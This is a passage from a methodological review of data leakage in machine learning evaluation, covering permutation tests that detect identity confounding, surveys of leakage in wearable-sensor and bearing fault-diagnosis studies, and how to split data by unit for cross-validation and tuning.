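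With the formula above, a real score that beats every shuffle has a p-value of zero, which is too small for a finite number of shuffles. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) uses the standard correction, which adds one to both the count and $B$. The smallest possible p-value is then $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. The number of people also limits the p-value. There are only 70 ways to label four of eight people "ill", and one of them, the exact reverse of the real labels, divides people into the same two groups. A classifier that treats the two labels alike gets the same score on the real and reversed labels, so its p-value can't fall below 2/70, or about 0.03.

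A centre slightly above 0.5 does not prove that the classifier recognises individuals. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated data from 13 patients and 7 healthy people with a disease effect but no personal signatures, and the shuffled scores still had a median of 0.55. Shuffling rarely gives the two real groups the same proportion of "ill" labels. In the most likely outcome, 8 of the 13 "ill" labels go to real patients and 5 go to healthy people, so 62% of the patients and 71% of the healthy people are labelled "ill". A classifier that detects only the disease can exploit this difference and score about 0.55. The researchers count this as a form of identity confounding, but it does not involve recognising individuals. The effect is also too small to explain a centre of 0.8 or 0.9.

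### Voices and finger taps in Parkinson's disease

The main data came from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease used their phones to record their voices and their tapping on the screen. Chaibub Neto and colleagues first took 11 male patients and 11 healthy men who had each contributed at least 100 records. They trained a random forest on half the records, using 13 features for voice and 41 for tapping.

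For voice, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.952 with the real labels and a median AUROC of 0.954 with shuffled labels (p = 0.58). The apparently excellent classifier was therefore no better at diagnosing Parkinson's disease than at telling apart two arbitrary groups of men. The researchers repeated the test on 30 random splits, and the p-value was never below 0.05.

For tapping, the shuffled scores were also far above 0.5, but the real score was in their upper tail, with a p-value of 0.014. The random forest had learned to recognise people and also something the patients shared. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a voice recording contains more personal information than a tapping game. Some of that information may come from background noise or the distance between mouth and phone rather than from the speaker.

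They found the same problem in two smaller sets of voice recordings. One is the set that Datta and Miranda Soberanis later used to compare splits, and the other has 26 recordings from each of 40 people. In both, the shuffled scores centred far above 0.5 and were more spread out than in mPower because the test sets were smaller.

The researchers then repeated the mPower analysis with more people, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping. The shuffled scores fell as the number of people grew, though for voice they remained very high. With 240 people, the real voice scores began to move towards the upper tail of the shuffled scores. Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the same explanation as Saeb and colleagues, that people are harder to tell apart when there are more of them.

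That is probably right, but the groups differed in records per person as well as in size. The smallest groups had at least 100 records per person, the middle ones at least 50 and the largest at least 10. The researchers found that a classifier recognises people better when it has more training data, so fewer records per person could also have lowered the scores. To separate the two effects, one could keep ten records per person at every group size.

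### Strong recognition can hide a real signal or none

The test checks a random split for leakage, but it does not estimate how well a model would do on new units. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one doesn't give that estimate either. Two recent studies of brain signals show why.

Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025), in *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, used recordings from 26 mice of two genotypes, cut into 58,135 one-second samples. Under a random split, a small neural network identified the genotype with an AUROC of 0.980. When they replaced each mouse's genotype with a random label, its AUROC was 0.979. On mice outside the training data, the network's AUROC for the real genotype was 0.639, with a standard deviation of 0.118 across folds.

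Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, used a different check that takes far less computation. They trained a classifier on EEG segments from 63 people, 33 of them with major depression, to identify the person behind each segment. The classifier was given no diagnoses; the researchers looked up the diagnosis of each person it named. This gave an AUROC of 1.000 for depression. An ordinary classifier scored 0.9996 under a random split and still reached 0.939 on new people.

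Recognition alone was enough for a nearly perfect score in both datasets, yet the scores on new units were 0.64 and 0.94. When recognition already brings the score close to 1, a real signal cannot raise it much further, so a high p-value is weak evidence that the signal is absent. The evidence of absence is stronger for the mPower voice data because a separate test under a grouped split did not detect the disease either.

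The check that Ugail and colleagues used shows that the features contain enough information to identify people, but a classifier trained on diagnoses may not use that information. The permutation test avoids this weakness because the same kind of classifier has to learn labels of the same form as the real ones.

Researchers can also shuffle labels between people under a grouped split, to test whether a classifier's accuracy could be due to luck. The shuffled scores centre on chance because recognising people from the training data does not help to classify new people. In *A Multi-Sensor, Multi-Movement Exploratory Study of Motion Tape Strain Data*, a classifier identified people with low back pain with 95% accuracy when the test people were not in the training data. Over 1,000 shuffles, the accuracy centred on 50% and never exceeded 70%. This supports the claim that the 95% was not luck,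 but does not show how much a random split would have inflated it.

For this version, Alve adds the condition that every step that uses the labels, including the choice between models, must run again after each shuffle. In simulations with no real effect and eight candidate models, the test gave a false positive 24% of the time when the originally chosen model was kept fixed, and 4% of the time when the choice was repeated. The intended rate was 5%.

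*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents an R package that can automate part of this work. The package audits trained models for leakage, and one of its checks compares a model's performance with its performance on shuffled labels. As with the eight people, the meaning of the comparison depends on whether the shuffle keeps each unit's samples together.

### Units with several labels

The test does not apply directly when the same unit has different labels in different samples, as with a person who sits, walks and climbs stairs, or an Ottawa bearing that is healthy in one recording and faulty in the next. Chaibub Neto and colleagues left such cases to future work and suggested restricting which labels can be swapped.

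One restriction is to shuffle labels only within each unit. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) does this for computer programs that each have several kinds of fault. Every program keeps its mix of labels, but the labels no longer match the samples. A score above chance then shows that the model recognises the program and predicts the faults that are common in it. Units with only one label contribute nothing, as *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons* notes for some of its mice.

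This version misses an important kind of leak. Ann and Ben, the two phone owners from the earlier example, each walk and climb stairs equally often. The nearest-neighbour classifier was 100% accurate under a random split but 50% accurate on a new person. Despite this leak, shuffling the labels within each person would lower its accuracy to 50%, which suggests no leak.

Swapping all of a person's labels together would reveal whether a classifier relies on recognizing that person. *Detecting sleep deprivation from running biomechanics using machine learning classification* uses such swaps under a grouped split to test whether accuracy is better than chance. Each runner has samples from both a normal and a sleep-deprived state, and one coin flip per runner decides whether all of that runner's labels are swapped. Under a random split, the same coin flips would measure recognition. If Ben's "walking"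 and "climbing" labels were swapped in both the training and test sets, the nearest-neighbour classifier would still get every sample right, because it only needs to find Ben's other samples of the same activity.

### How the test would apply to bearings

Each Paderborn bearing has one label, so the original test applies. Vieira and colleagues use 17 of these bearings: six healthy, six with inner-ring damage and five with outer-ring damage. In a hypothetical test on this set, an engineer would shuffle the 17 labels among the bearings, give all 80 recordings of each bearing its new label, then train the network and calculate the macro AUROC. The labels can be assigned in about 5.7 million ways, so the number of bearings would hardly limit how small the p-value could be. Training time would limit it, but a few dozen shuffles are enough to locate the centre of the distribution of shuffled-label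 AUROCs.

If the data were split randomly or by repetition, the scores with shuffled labels would probably be close to 100%, as the scores with real labels were for new repetitions from known bearings.

A condition-wise split would be more interesting because the result is harder to predict. Carlson and colleagues ran a comparable check on EEG from 16 people recorded in three sessions. They gave each person one of five labels at random and tested the network on a session held out of training. It was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 20.9% on new people, so the personal signatures lasted from one session to another.

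With the Paderborn data, the engineer could train on the three conditions at 1,500 revolutions per minute and test on the one at 900. If the shuffled scores stayed high, the network would be recognising bearings across speeds, and its real score under this split would be inflated. If the shuffled scores fell to about 50%, the network would not be recognising the bearings at the new speed. Shuffled scores centred a little above 50% would be ambiguous, because real fault signals can raise them slightly, as the disease did in the simulation with 13 patients.

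The test cannot distinguish learning the faults from learning the bearings in the small CWRU experiment, where the network trained on three bearings, each with a different fault type. Shuffling three labels between three bearings only renames the classes, so all six arrangements would give the same score, apart from randomness in training. The test needs several units per class, so that a shuffle can put bearings with different faults under one label.

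## Surveys of published studies

If researchers describe how they split their samples, a reader can usually tell whether samples from one unit could have ended up in both the training and test sets. This helps outsiders, who often have neither the data nor the working copy of the method that a permutation test needs. Four teams have checked published papers this way. Saeb and colleagues covered medical studies that used phones and wearable sensors. Wheat and colleagues and Vieira and colleagues covered work on bearings, as did Thomas Rauber and colleagues in *An experimental methodology to evaluate machine learning methods for fault diagnosis* (2021).

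| Survey | Papers counted | Open to leakage | Judged sound | Unclear, or in neither group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | 62 on phones and wearables, from 2010 on | 28 | 34 | Left out of the count |
| Rauber and colleagues | 41 using CWRU, 2008–2020 | 40 | 1 | – |
| Wheat and colleagues | 55 using Paderborn, 2020–2024 | 10 | 6 | 39 |
| Vieira and colleagues | 18 on bearings, 2025 | 17 | 0 | 1 |

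The teams chose their papers differently and had different rules for what counts as a leak, so the rows are not directly comparable.

### Phones and wearables

The medical survey has the best-documented method. Saeb and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2010 onwards with "wearable", "smartphone" or "accelerometer" in the title. The text also had to contain "cross-validation" and at least one of the words "diagnosis", "disease" and "rehabilitation". The search returned 369 papers, of which they screened the first 200. They dropped 113 after reading the title and abstract, mostly because the work did not involve a clinical outcome. They dropped another 25 after reading the full text.

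The survey excluded studies with only one record per person, where random and grouped splits are equivalent. It also excluded models trained separately for each person, since nobody expects them to work on other people. The 28 papers with random splits therefore all had several records per person and used one model for everyone.

A paper counted as grouped if it reported splitting by person or keeping the test people out of training, or if the lists of people in the training and test sets did not overlap. It counted as random if it described shuffling the whole dataset, if the lists did overlap, or if there were more folds than people, since each fold in a grouped split needs at least one person. Two of the researchers coded the papers and had only four disagreements to settle.

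Papers that met none of these conditions were not counted, which probably makes the 45% share of random splits a little too low. For example, a paper that reported only ten-fold cross-validation on 20 people would be left out, because that description fits either kind of split. Researchers who group their data usually mention it, so more of the unclear papers probably used random splits than grouped ones.

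The effect is limited because at most 25 papers can have dropped out for this reason. If all 25 were unclear and had used grouped splits, the share of random splits would be 28 of the 87 papers that the search found, or 32%. If all 25 had used random splits, the share would be 53 of 87, or 61%.

### Bearings

The count for CWRU comes from a master's dissertation that Rauber supervised. Loca (2020), in *Uma metodologia experimental para avaliar abordagens de aprendizado de máquina*, compared 29 papers that used the dataset. Loca calls them representative but does not describe a literature search. In 28 of them, the training and test data came from the same source. In 16, the authors did not mention whether their segments overlapped, so a reader cannot tell whether the two sets also shared raw values. Four papers had no separate test data and scored the model on its training samples, and two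 of these reported 100% accuracy.

At least two of the 28 papers were by Rauber, so the criticism includes the group's own earlier work.

Rauber and colleagues then published a larger review. According to Vieira and colleagues, it found that 40 of 41 CWRU papers had designs open to "similarity bias", in which the test samples closely resemble the training samples. The criterion is resemblance rather than a shared bearing, but in CWRU the most similar samples are segments of one recording or recordings of one bearing. The review's count covers designs that allowed a leak and does not measure how much any of the 40 scores would fall under a grouped split.

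In the Paderborn survey, Wheat and colleagues found that only six of 55 papers dealt with the problem properly, and they identified ten as likely to be affected. The remaining 39 belong to neither group, so the survey does not show that they leaked. They may well include papers with too little detail to judge.

Vieira and colleagues write that earlier surveys found problems with data splitting in more than 90% of published papers. Combining the CWRU and Paderborn counts gives 89 of 96 papers, or 93%, if all 49 Paderborn papers without a sound split are counted as faulty. Counting only the ten likely Paderborn cases gives 50 of 96, or 52%. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how many papers fail to show that they avoided leakage, but the evidence is too weak to use it as an estimate of how many had leakage.

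For 2025, Vieira and colleagues did their own count. They searched one journal, Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing, for "bearing fault diagnosis" and "machine learning", and got 195 papers. From those that trained and tested a supervised model on a single dataset, they drew ten at random. They then added eight papers from elsewhere and do not explain how they picked them. The two parts of the sample look rather different:

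| Split | Ten drawn at random | Eight added |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 5 |
| Condition-wise | 6 | 3 |
| Not described | 1 | 0 |
| Grouped by bearing | 0 | 0 |

Only the first column supports an estimate for other papers, and only for those in one journal. If a quarter of the eligible papers had used and described a grouped split, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. So grouped splits were probably uncommon in that journal in 2025, but a sample of ten is too small to rule them out.

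Whether the nine condition-wise papers are in error depends on what they claim. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. By that definition, the nine papers are in error only if they make claims about new bearings. Vieira and colleagues recorded how each paper split its data but not what it claimed, so their count of 17 out of 18 is an upper limit on the number of papers in error, unless the one undescribed split also leaked.

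The bearing surveys may also show a change in the kind of leak. In nearly all the older CWRU papers that Loca reviewed, training and test data came from the same source. By 2025, half of the papers in the small sample separated operating conditions, most often motor loads, and all but one explained how they had split the data. Vieira and colleagues also think that more authors now describe their splits. If the trend is real, researchers have begun to deal with segment-level leakage while unit-level leakage has continued. The evidence is thin because the surveys used different samples, coders and coding rules.

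### The errors that papers report

Saeb and colleagues also compared the errors reported in the two groups of papers, using the 47 of the 62 papers from which they could extract an accuracy. The median error was 5.6% with random splits and 13.0% with grouped splits. A rank-sum test, which sorts all the papers by error and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, gave a p-value below 0.01.

The difference of 7.4 points is in the direction expected from leakage, but it does not measure how much leakage inflates reported performance. The test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not control for other differences between the papers. One study may detect falls and another depression, with different sensors, numbers of patients and mixes of classes, and a different mix of classes changes the error rate even without leakage.

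The extraction rules also add some noise. When a paper reported results for several classifiers or feature sets, Saeb and colleagues used the best result, so teams that tried more classifiers had more chances of a low error. When a paper reported an F1 score, they used it in place of accuracy, although the two can differ a lot when one class is rare.

These differences could widen or narrow the gap. If researchers with few patients tend to choose random splits because they can hardly fill separate folds, then the random group contains the harder problems and the comparison understates the inflation. It also understates the inflation if teams tend not to publish poor scores from grouped splits. But if random splits are more common in easy tasks, part of the 7.4 points does not come from leakage. Only experiments that rescore the same data, like the one Saeb's team ran on everyday activities,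 can separate these possibilities.

None of the 2025 bearing papers used a grouped split, so there is no comparison group. Their scores vary little. Of the 18 papers in the sample that Vieira and colleagues examined, 17 reported results above 97%, including five that reported 100%. The other paper, which did not describe its split, reported above 94%. The older CWRU papers report similarly high scores. Of the 27 papers with an accuracy in the table that Loca compiled, 18 report at least 99%. The one paper that trained and tested on different sources reported 90%, which is among the three lowest figures.

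One of the perfect scores in that table came from a test on eight samples.

The 2025 papers with condition-wise splits did not report lower scores than those with random splits. All nine reported scores above 98.5%, and four reported 100%. A new condition should make the task harder, so this is some evidence that the models benefited from being trained on data from the same bearings. The evidence is weak, because a small change of load barely alters the vibration and a good model might perform well anyway.

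Scores this close to the maximum make methods hard to compare, even if one ignores the leak. When most methods score above 99%, a new method can beat them only by a fraction of a point, and that fraction may depend on how the researchers cut and shuffled the segments. Knap and colleagues similarly complain that researchers who use the same public dataset often differ in which subset they choose and how they process and split the signals, so it is unclear whether a higher score comes from a better method or an easier test.

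Poor reporting is also a problem in related work. Ferreira and de Sousa (2021), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Bearings*, audited 70 papers on predicting how long a machine part will last before it fails. They estimate that only about 11% describe the work well enough for others to repeat it. The audit covers many kinds of errors and omissions and does not count shared units, but a reader who cannot repeat an experiment often cannot check its split either.

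Saeb and colleagues found that papers using random splits were cited almost as often as papers using grouped splits, with medians of 9.0 and 10.5 citations. They conclude that the choice of split did not affect a paper's perceived impact. The comparison does not adjust for the papers' age or topic, so random splits could still reduce citations modestly, but a large reduction is unlikely.

### Counts of leakage in all fields

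The most widely quoted number on leakage, 294 affected studies across 17 fields, is much larger than any of these and measures something broader. It comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who collected 22 papers in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. An earlier version of their work, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), reported 329 affected studies, also across 17 fields.

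The 294 studies include every kind of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight:

- having no test set at all
- processing the training and test data together, for example to fill in missing values
- choosing features with the help of the test data
- duplicate samples
- features that give away the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure
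- training on data from after the test period
- dependence between training and test samples
- a test set that does not represent the population in the claim

Splitting one unit's samples between the training and test sets is the seventh kind of leakage, which they call "unfortunately common". Their example is a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. The study's claim was about new patients, but the model was tested on further images from patients in the training set. This kind of leakage also includes looser connections between samples, such as proteins from the same family.

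Kapoor and Narayanan's most detailed reanalysis, of civil war prediction, found kinds of leakage that did not involve shared units. Some researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and others had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, complex models no longer substantially outperformed logistic regression, so leakage had distorted the ranking of methods here too.

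The count has since more than doubled. Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* keeps a running list, which covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields when Kapoor and Narayanan updated it in May 2024. The number of reviews on the list had risen from 22 to 41, and a single review of legal research contributed 156 of the papers. The growth therefore reflects the number of reviews on the list and doesn't show whether leakage is becoming more common.

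The list does allow a rough estimate of how many papers had dependent training and test samples. Eleven of the 41 reviews report this problem. Eight of them list no other error, and they account for 108 affected papers. The other three, which include the legal review, list it together with other errors and account for 188 more. So between 108 and 296 of the 648 papers, or 17% to 46%, had dependent training and test samples. The number in which the samples came from one physical unit must be lower, since the category also includes other kinds of dependence. None of the surveys of wearables and bearings described above is on the list.

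The figures 294 and 648 are counts, and they cannot be converted to rates because many of the reviews do not give the number of papers they examined. Where they do, the rates for dependent samples differ widely. One review of brain imaging found the problem in 18 of 122 papers, while one of satellite imaging found it in all 17 papers. Reviewers who already suspect a problem may pick a literature where it is common, which would raise the rates.

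Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound. Fields have different names for the same mistakes, so they could not search for reviews systematically and must have missed some. Most reviewers also read only the text of the papers, not their code. The surveys of wearables and bearings would also miss a study that describes a grouped split but, because of a programming error, puts data from one person or bearing in both the training and test sets.

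## How to split data by unit

These errors are easy to make because a training program receives each segment as a row of numbers, which doesn't show which bearing it came from unless someone has recorded that. Avoiding them mostly requires doing the steps in the right order. The engineer first decides what will be new when the model is in use, then attaches a unit identifier to every sample, then divides the units. She cuts segments, creates extra training samples, scales the inputs and selects features only after the units are divided.

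### Choosing the unit and naming it

Units often sit inside larger ones. For eye scans, Baygin and colleagues list the levels as clinical centre, patient, eye and image. The researcher splits at the level that will be new when the model is used and keeps everything below it together. Both eyes of a patient stay on the same side of the split if the model is for new patients, but they can be on different sides if it will assess a second eye after the first. For bearings, the levels are the test rig, the bearing, its state of wear, the operating condition, the recording and the segment. A claim about new bearings needs a split by bearing, with all of a bearing's states, conditions and recordings on one side.

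The name of a split may not make clear whether it separates physical units. A "leave-one-recording-out" split, for example, keeps the other recordings of the same bearing in the training set.

Some datasets, such as Paderborn, give every bearing a code (e.g. KA04). *Lightweight Time-Frequency Vibration Sensing for Consumer Device Condition Monitoring* (2026) splits Paderborn by bearing but CWRU by motor load, on the grounds that CWRU lacks consistent bearing identifiers across conditions. But an engineer can build identifiers for CWRU's faulty bearings from the fault type, the fault size and the end of the motor, since each combination is a different bearing. The load is not part of the identifier, so all four recordings of the 7-mil inner-race fault at the drive end get the same one.

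### Fifteen bearings

Vieira and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary dataset of 15 bearings, of which five are healthy, five have an inner-race fault and five have an outer-race fault. Each bearing is recorded twice, at 1,800 and 1,200 revolutions per minute, with a different load and force each time. Three bearings from each health state go to training and two to the test, which gives 18 training recordings from nine bearings and 12 test recordings from the other six. There are ten ways to choose three of the five bearings in each state, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 such splits.

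If the 30 recordings were split at random into 18 for training and 12 for testing, only about one split in 17,000 would keep both recordings of every bearing in the same set. On average, about seven of the 12 test recordings would have the other recording of the same bearing in the training set.

In pseudocode, the grouped split and its check look like this:

```
for each health state:
    shuffle the list of bearings with that state
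    add the first 3 to TRAIN_IDS and the other 2 to TEST_IDS

train = segments from recordings whose bearing is in TRAIN_IDS
test  = segments from recordings whose bearing is in TEST_IDS

if any bearing ID occurs in both train and test: stop with an error
if any health state is missing from train or test: stop with an error

fit the scaling and feature selection on train
apply them unchanged to test
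```

The check reads the identifiers from the finished segments instead of comparing the two lists at the top, so it also finds mistakes made in between. *EMFE* (2026), a study that classifies blood cells as infected with malaria or not, runs a similar check on every fold of every analysis. But the check compares only names, so if the identifier column contained recording numbers, the program would report no overlap even with every bearing on both sides of the split. Counting the distinct identifiers is a simple safeguard, since there should be 15 here, not 30.

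### What has to wait until after the split

Cutting recordings into segments before splitting does no harm if every segment keeps its bearing's identifier and the split uses it. Splitting first is safer because it doesn't depend on tracking identifiers through the segmentation. Knap and colleagues assign whole recordings to the training and test sets, then cut them into windows that overlap by up to 75% in the training set and 50% in the test set. This overlap can't cause leakage between the sets because they share no recordings.

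The same goes for augmentation, which makes extra training samples by altering real ones. Vieira and colleagues take one-second pieces from random positions in a recording and multiply each by a random number to imitate a stronger or weaker signal. They do this only to the training data.

Scaling and feature selection can leak information from the test set even if every segment has the right identifier. Scaling usually subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation. If the engineer calculates these from all 15 bearings, the test bearings influence the model's inputs. The effect may be small in a large and uniform dataset, but it could be larger here because six of the 15 bearings are in the test set. A fixed conversion, such as from volts to units of acceleration, doesn't depend on the dataset, so the engineer can apply it before or after the split.

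Feature selection can do far more damage. Suppose the engineer wants to detect inner-race faults and has 10,000 features that are unrelated to faults but steady within each bearing. By chance alone, about seven of them will separate the five inner-race bearings perfectly from the other ten. If she selects features using all the bearings, she will find these seven, which will give a perfect score on the test bearings too. If she uses only the nine training bearings, about 240 features will separate them perfectly, but most will fail on the test bearings, so the score will correctly show that she has found no useful features.

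Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example with the same number of noise features and 60 samples with random labels. Accuracy is 93.3% when feature selection uses all the samples and 51.7% when the selection is repeated within each training fold. A grouped split alone does not prevent this error.

### Folds made of whole units

A single split tests the model on only six of the 15 bearings. *Grouped k-fold* cross-validation puts each bearing in the test set once. In the example, with five folds of three bearings, each model trains on 12 bearings and is tested on the other three.

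Plain grouped k-fold assigns units to folds without using their labels. If an engineer randomly assigns the 15 bearings to folds of three, a given fold has only a 27% chance of containing all three health states. If a fold has no bearing with an inner-race fault, the AUROC for that fault is undefined in that fold, because there are no positive samples to rank against the others.

*Stratified grouped k-fold* tries to give each fold the same mix of classes while keeping each unit in a single fold. The scikit-learn version starts with the groups whose samples are most concentrated in one or a few classes. It puts each group into the fold where it leaves the class mix most even and never revises earlier choices, so the folds can be uneven even when a perfectly even division exists. According to scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold*, the method may not be able to balance the classes at all when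 a few groups contain most of the samples. For a dataset like the 15 bearings, where each unit has one label and the same amount of data, it is simpler to divide the bearings among the folds separately for each health state.

The class with the fewest units limits the number of folds. Only five of the 17 Paderborn bearings that Vieira's team uses have outer-ring damage, so with ten folds, at least five test sets would contain no bearing with that damage.

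*Leave-one-group-out* is the extreme case, with a single unit in each test set. It trains on as many units as possible, but if each unit has one label, every test set contains a single class and AUROC can't be calculated for any single fold. The researcher has to pool the predictions from all the models to calculate it, although a score of 0.6 from one model may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

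The usual scikit-learn function for making one training and one test set, `train_test_split`, can balance classes but cannot keep groups together. `GroupShuffleSplit` keeps them together by assigning whole groups at random to one set or the other. It can also make many such splits, to show how much the score depends on which units are in the test set.

### Tuning inside the training units

Most models have settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate of a neural network. If she tries many settings on the test bearings and reports the best score, part of that score is luck with those bearings. She needs to choose the settings on a separate set of bearings.

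*Nested grouped cross-validation* does this with two loops. With the 15 bearings, the outer loop holds out three at a time. The inner loop divides the remaining 12 into four folds, trains each candidate on nine bearings and scores it on the other three. The researcher takes the setting with the best average, retrains on all 12 bearings and tests once on the three in the outer fold. She then repeats the whole search for the next outer fold, which may lead to a different setting. For $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ candidate settings, Baygin and colleagues count

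$$K_o\,(K_i\,|\Lambda| + 1)$$

training runs. In *EMFE*, with 20 outer folds, three inner folds and 15 candidate settings per outer fold, that comes to 920 for one model.

The inner folds have to be grouped too. If segments of one bearing are on both sides of an inner split, the search favours settings that help the model recognise individual bearings. The outer score is still a fair estimate for the chosen model, but another model may have done better on new bearings. On Paderborn, for example, an engineer who tuned on known bearings under a new condition would pick the frequency input and correctly report a score of about 60 on new bearings, when the envelope input would have given 74. A leak in the inner loop can therefore lower the final score instead of inflating it as a leak in the outer loop does.

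*When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026), which predicts how long a bearing will last, has this kind of leak. For each operating condition, it develops the model on four bearings and tests it on a fifth. It holds out a random 20% of the windows from those four to decide when to stop training. The study calls this inner split optimistic and does not count it as evidence of performance on new bearings. The leak could still have reduced accuracy somewhat, because the error on windows from known bearings may keep falling after the network has started to memorise them.

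The benchmark by Knap and colleagues may have the same weakness. They tune their classical models by five-fold cross-validation on heavily overlapping windows from the training data, but do not say whether they keep all windows from the same recording or bearing in one fold.

In nested cross-validation, the identifiers have to reach both the inner search and the outer loop. scikit-learn's *SLEP006*, the design document for passing metadata such as these identifiers between parts of the library, lists nested grouped cross-validation among the workflows that were not possible before. scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* explains that when this feature is switched on, the grouped splitters are set to receive the identifiers by default.

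With few units, the chosen settings can vary a lot between outer folds. In Korkmaz's three-fold example, on data with no real signal, the search chose penalties of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003. Such a spread suggests the search is fitting noise. One precaution is the one-standard-error rule, which normally takes the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best, so that small chance differences don't lead to a needlessly complicated model. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) uses this rule with 308 patients.

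### A cheaper scheme that reuses the bearings

Nested tuning soon requires a lot of computation. Vieira and colleagues consider five batch sizes, four learning rates and three ways of normalising the input, which makes 60 combinations. They also want to average over 100 splits, because scores vary so much between them. Searching all 60 combinations with five inner splits in each of the 100 splits would take 30,100 training runs for each network and input.

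They use two stages instead. On Ottawa and Paderborn, they first try the settings on five splits by bearing and keep the combination with the highest average score. They then retrain the network with those settings on 100 different splits by bearing and report the average. Even if the first stage tries every combination, this takes only 400 runs.

The evaluation splits all differ from the tuning splits but use the same bearings. Each Ottawa tuning split puts two of the five bearings with a given fault in the test set. The chance that a particular bearing is in none of the five tuning test sets is about $0.6^5$, or 8%. Nearly every bearing in the final tests was therefore used to choose the settings.

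Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may have used some of the test data, and argue that 100 splits dilute the influence of any one part of it. More splits do make the average less dependent on any single division of the bearings, but settings that happen to suit these 20 bearings will suit them in all 100 tests.

The resulting bias is probably small, because no network trains on the bearings it is tested on and one combination of settings has to work for all the splits. On Ottawa, the chosen network with the frequency input scored 93.2 in tuning and 93.1 in the evaluation, so luck with the five tuning splits hardly mattered. Only nested tuning or a set of bearings kept out of tuning could reveal a bias that raises both scores equally.

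The team tuned the random cropping and scaling for augmentation on Ottawa, then used the same values for CWRU and Paderborn. This avoided the problem on those two datasets because their bearings weren't used to choose the values.

### Fault size as the grouping variable

A researcher who has no bearing identifiers may look for another column that separates the bearings. Hendriks and colleagues split CWRU by fault size, training on one of the three sizes and testing on the other two. Matania and colleagues recommend keeping all recordings with the same fault shape together in any dataset. This works on CWRU and Paderborn because no bearing in either dataset has faults of more than one size.

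Splitting by severity fails on the Ottawa dataset because it puts the same bearings on both sides of the split. A safe split assigns three of the five bearings for each fault type to one side and keeps all three recordings of each bearing together, including the healthy one.

Splitting by fault size has another drawback, even where it separates the bearings. The training set may contain only 7-mil faults, whereas a company that collects data from its own machines would have faults of many sizes. For CWRU, Vieira and colleagues therefore draw the fault size to hold out separately for each combination of fault type and motor end. There are six combinations with three sizes each, so six of the 18 faulty bearings go to the test set and 12 to the training set. The training set contains every size in all but three of the 729 possible splits, because only those three hold out the same size for every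 combination.

Even when the grouping variable is correct, other factors may change with it. In HUST, another bearing dataset, each bearing also has a different geometry, and *When Labels Are Scarce* points out that a split by bearing cannot separate the effect of a new bearing from the effect of a new geometry.

### Whole recordings, but sometimes the same bearings

The benchmark by Knap and colleagues shows why "leakage-safe" needs a stated level, such as segment or bearing. In all six scenarios, each recording is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This prevents segment-level leakage, but three of the scenarios test the model on bearings that are also in the training set. The table gives the macro-F1 of the best classical model and the best neural network in each scenario.

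| What is new in the test | Bearings in training and test | Best classical model | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, motor load | Same | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CWRU, sampling rate | Same | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| CWRU, fault size | Different | 0.401 | 0.512 |
| Paderborn, operating condition | Same | 0.491 | 0.537 |
| Paderborn, natural instead of artificial damage | Different | 0.634 | 0.637 |
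| Paderborn, bearings | Different | 0.355 | 0.326 |

The test on a new load and the test on new Paderborn bearings both pass the benchmark's check for shared recordings, but the score is about 0.99 on the new load and 0.35 on the new bearings. Someone who read only that the evaluation was leakage-safe could take either number as the expected performance on a new bearing. Knap and colleagues avoid this confusion by stating what changes in each scenario.

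The rest of the table shows that shared bearings are only one influence on the score. The lowest classical score comes from a test on bearings that also appear in the training data, but at a new sampling rate. Knap and colleagues do not resample the signals, so a window of 2,048 values covers about five turns of the shaft in training but little more than one in the test. That difference is probably enough to cause errors in any model. The test on natural damage uses only new bearings and still has the best Paderborn score, although it has three classes and the other two Paderborn tests have four.

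The figures are also slightly too high, because each comes from whichever model did best in that test. When the team retrained the selected neural networks from three random starting points, their average scores were never higher than the original scores and were usually a little lower.

### When a class has only one unit

A grouped split needs at least two units in every class, one for training and one for testing. The CWRU bearing dataset has only one pair of healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor, so any split of its healthy recordings leaks.

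The simplest solution is to leave out the healthy class, as Matania and colleagues do. The model then only has to identify the type of a fault that someone has already detected. A major drawback is that the test no longer measures false alarms on healthy machines. Matania and colleagues consider detecting a fault more important than identifying its type, because maintenance staff will replace a damaged bearing whichever part has failed.

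Vieira and colleagues use sensor position to keep the healthy class. In most CWRU recordings, one end of the motor has a faulty bearing and the other a healthy one, and each end has its own sensor. They treat the two signals as separate samples. In one split, all healthy training signals come from the fan end and all healthy test signals from the drive end, so the two sets contain different healthy bearings. A second split swaps the ends.

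Each version has to discard some signals. The healthy drive-end signals from the training recordings can't be used for training, because the healthy drive-end bearing is in the test set. They can't be used for testing either, because they may contain traces of the faulty bearing at the other end, which is in the training set. For the same reason, the team drops the recordings in which both bearings are healthy. With 12 faulty bearings in training and six in the test, each at four loads, the 144 signals are divided as follows.

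| Signal | Training | Test | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
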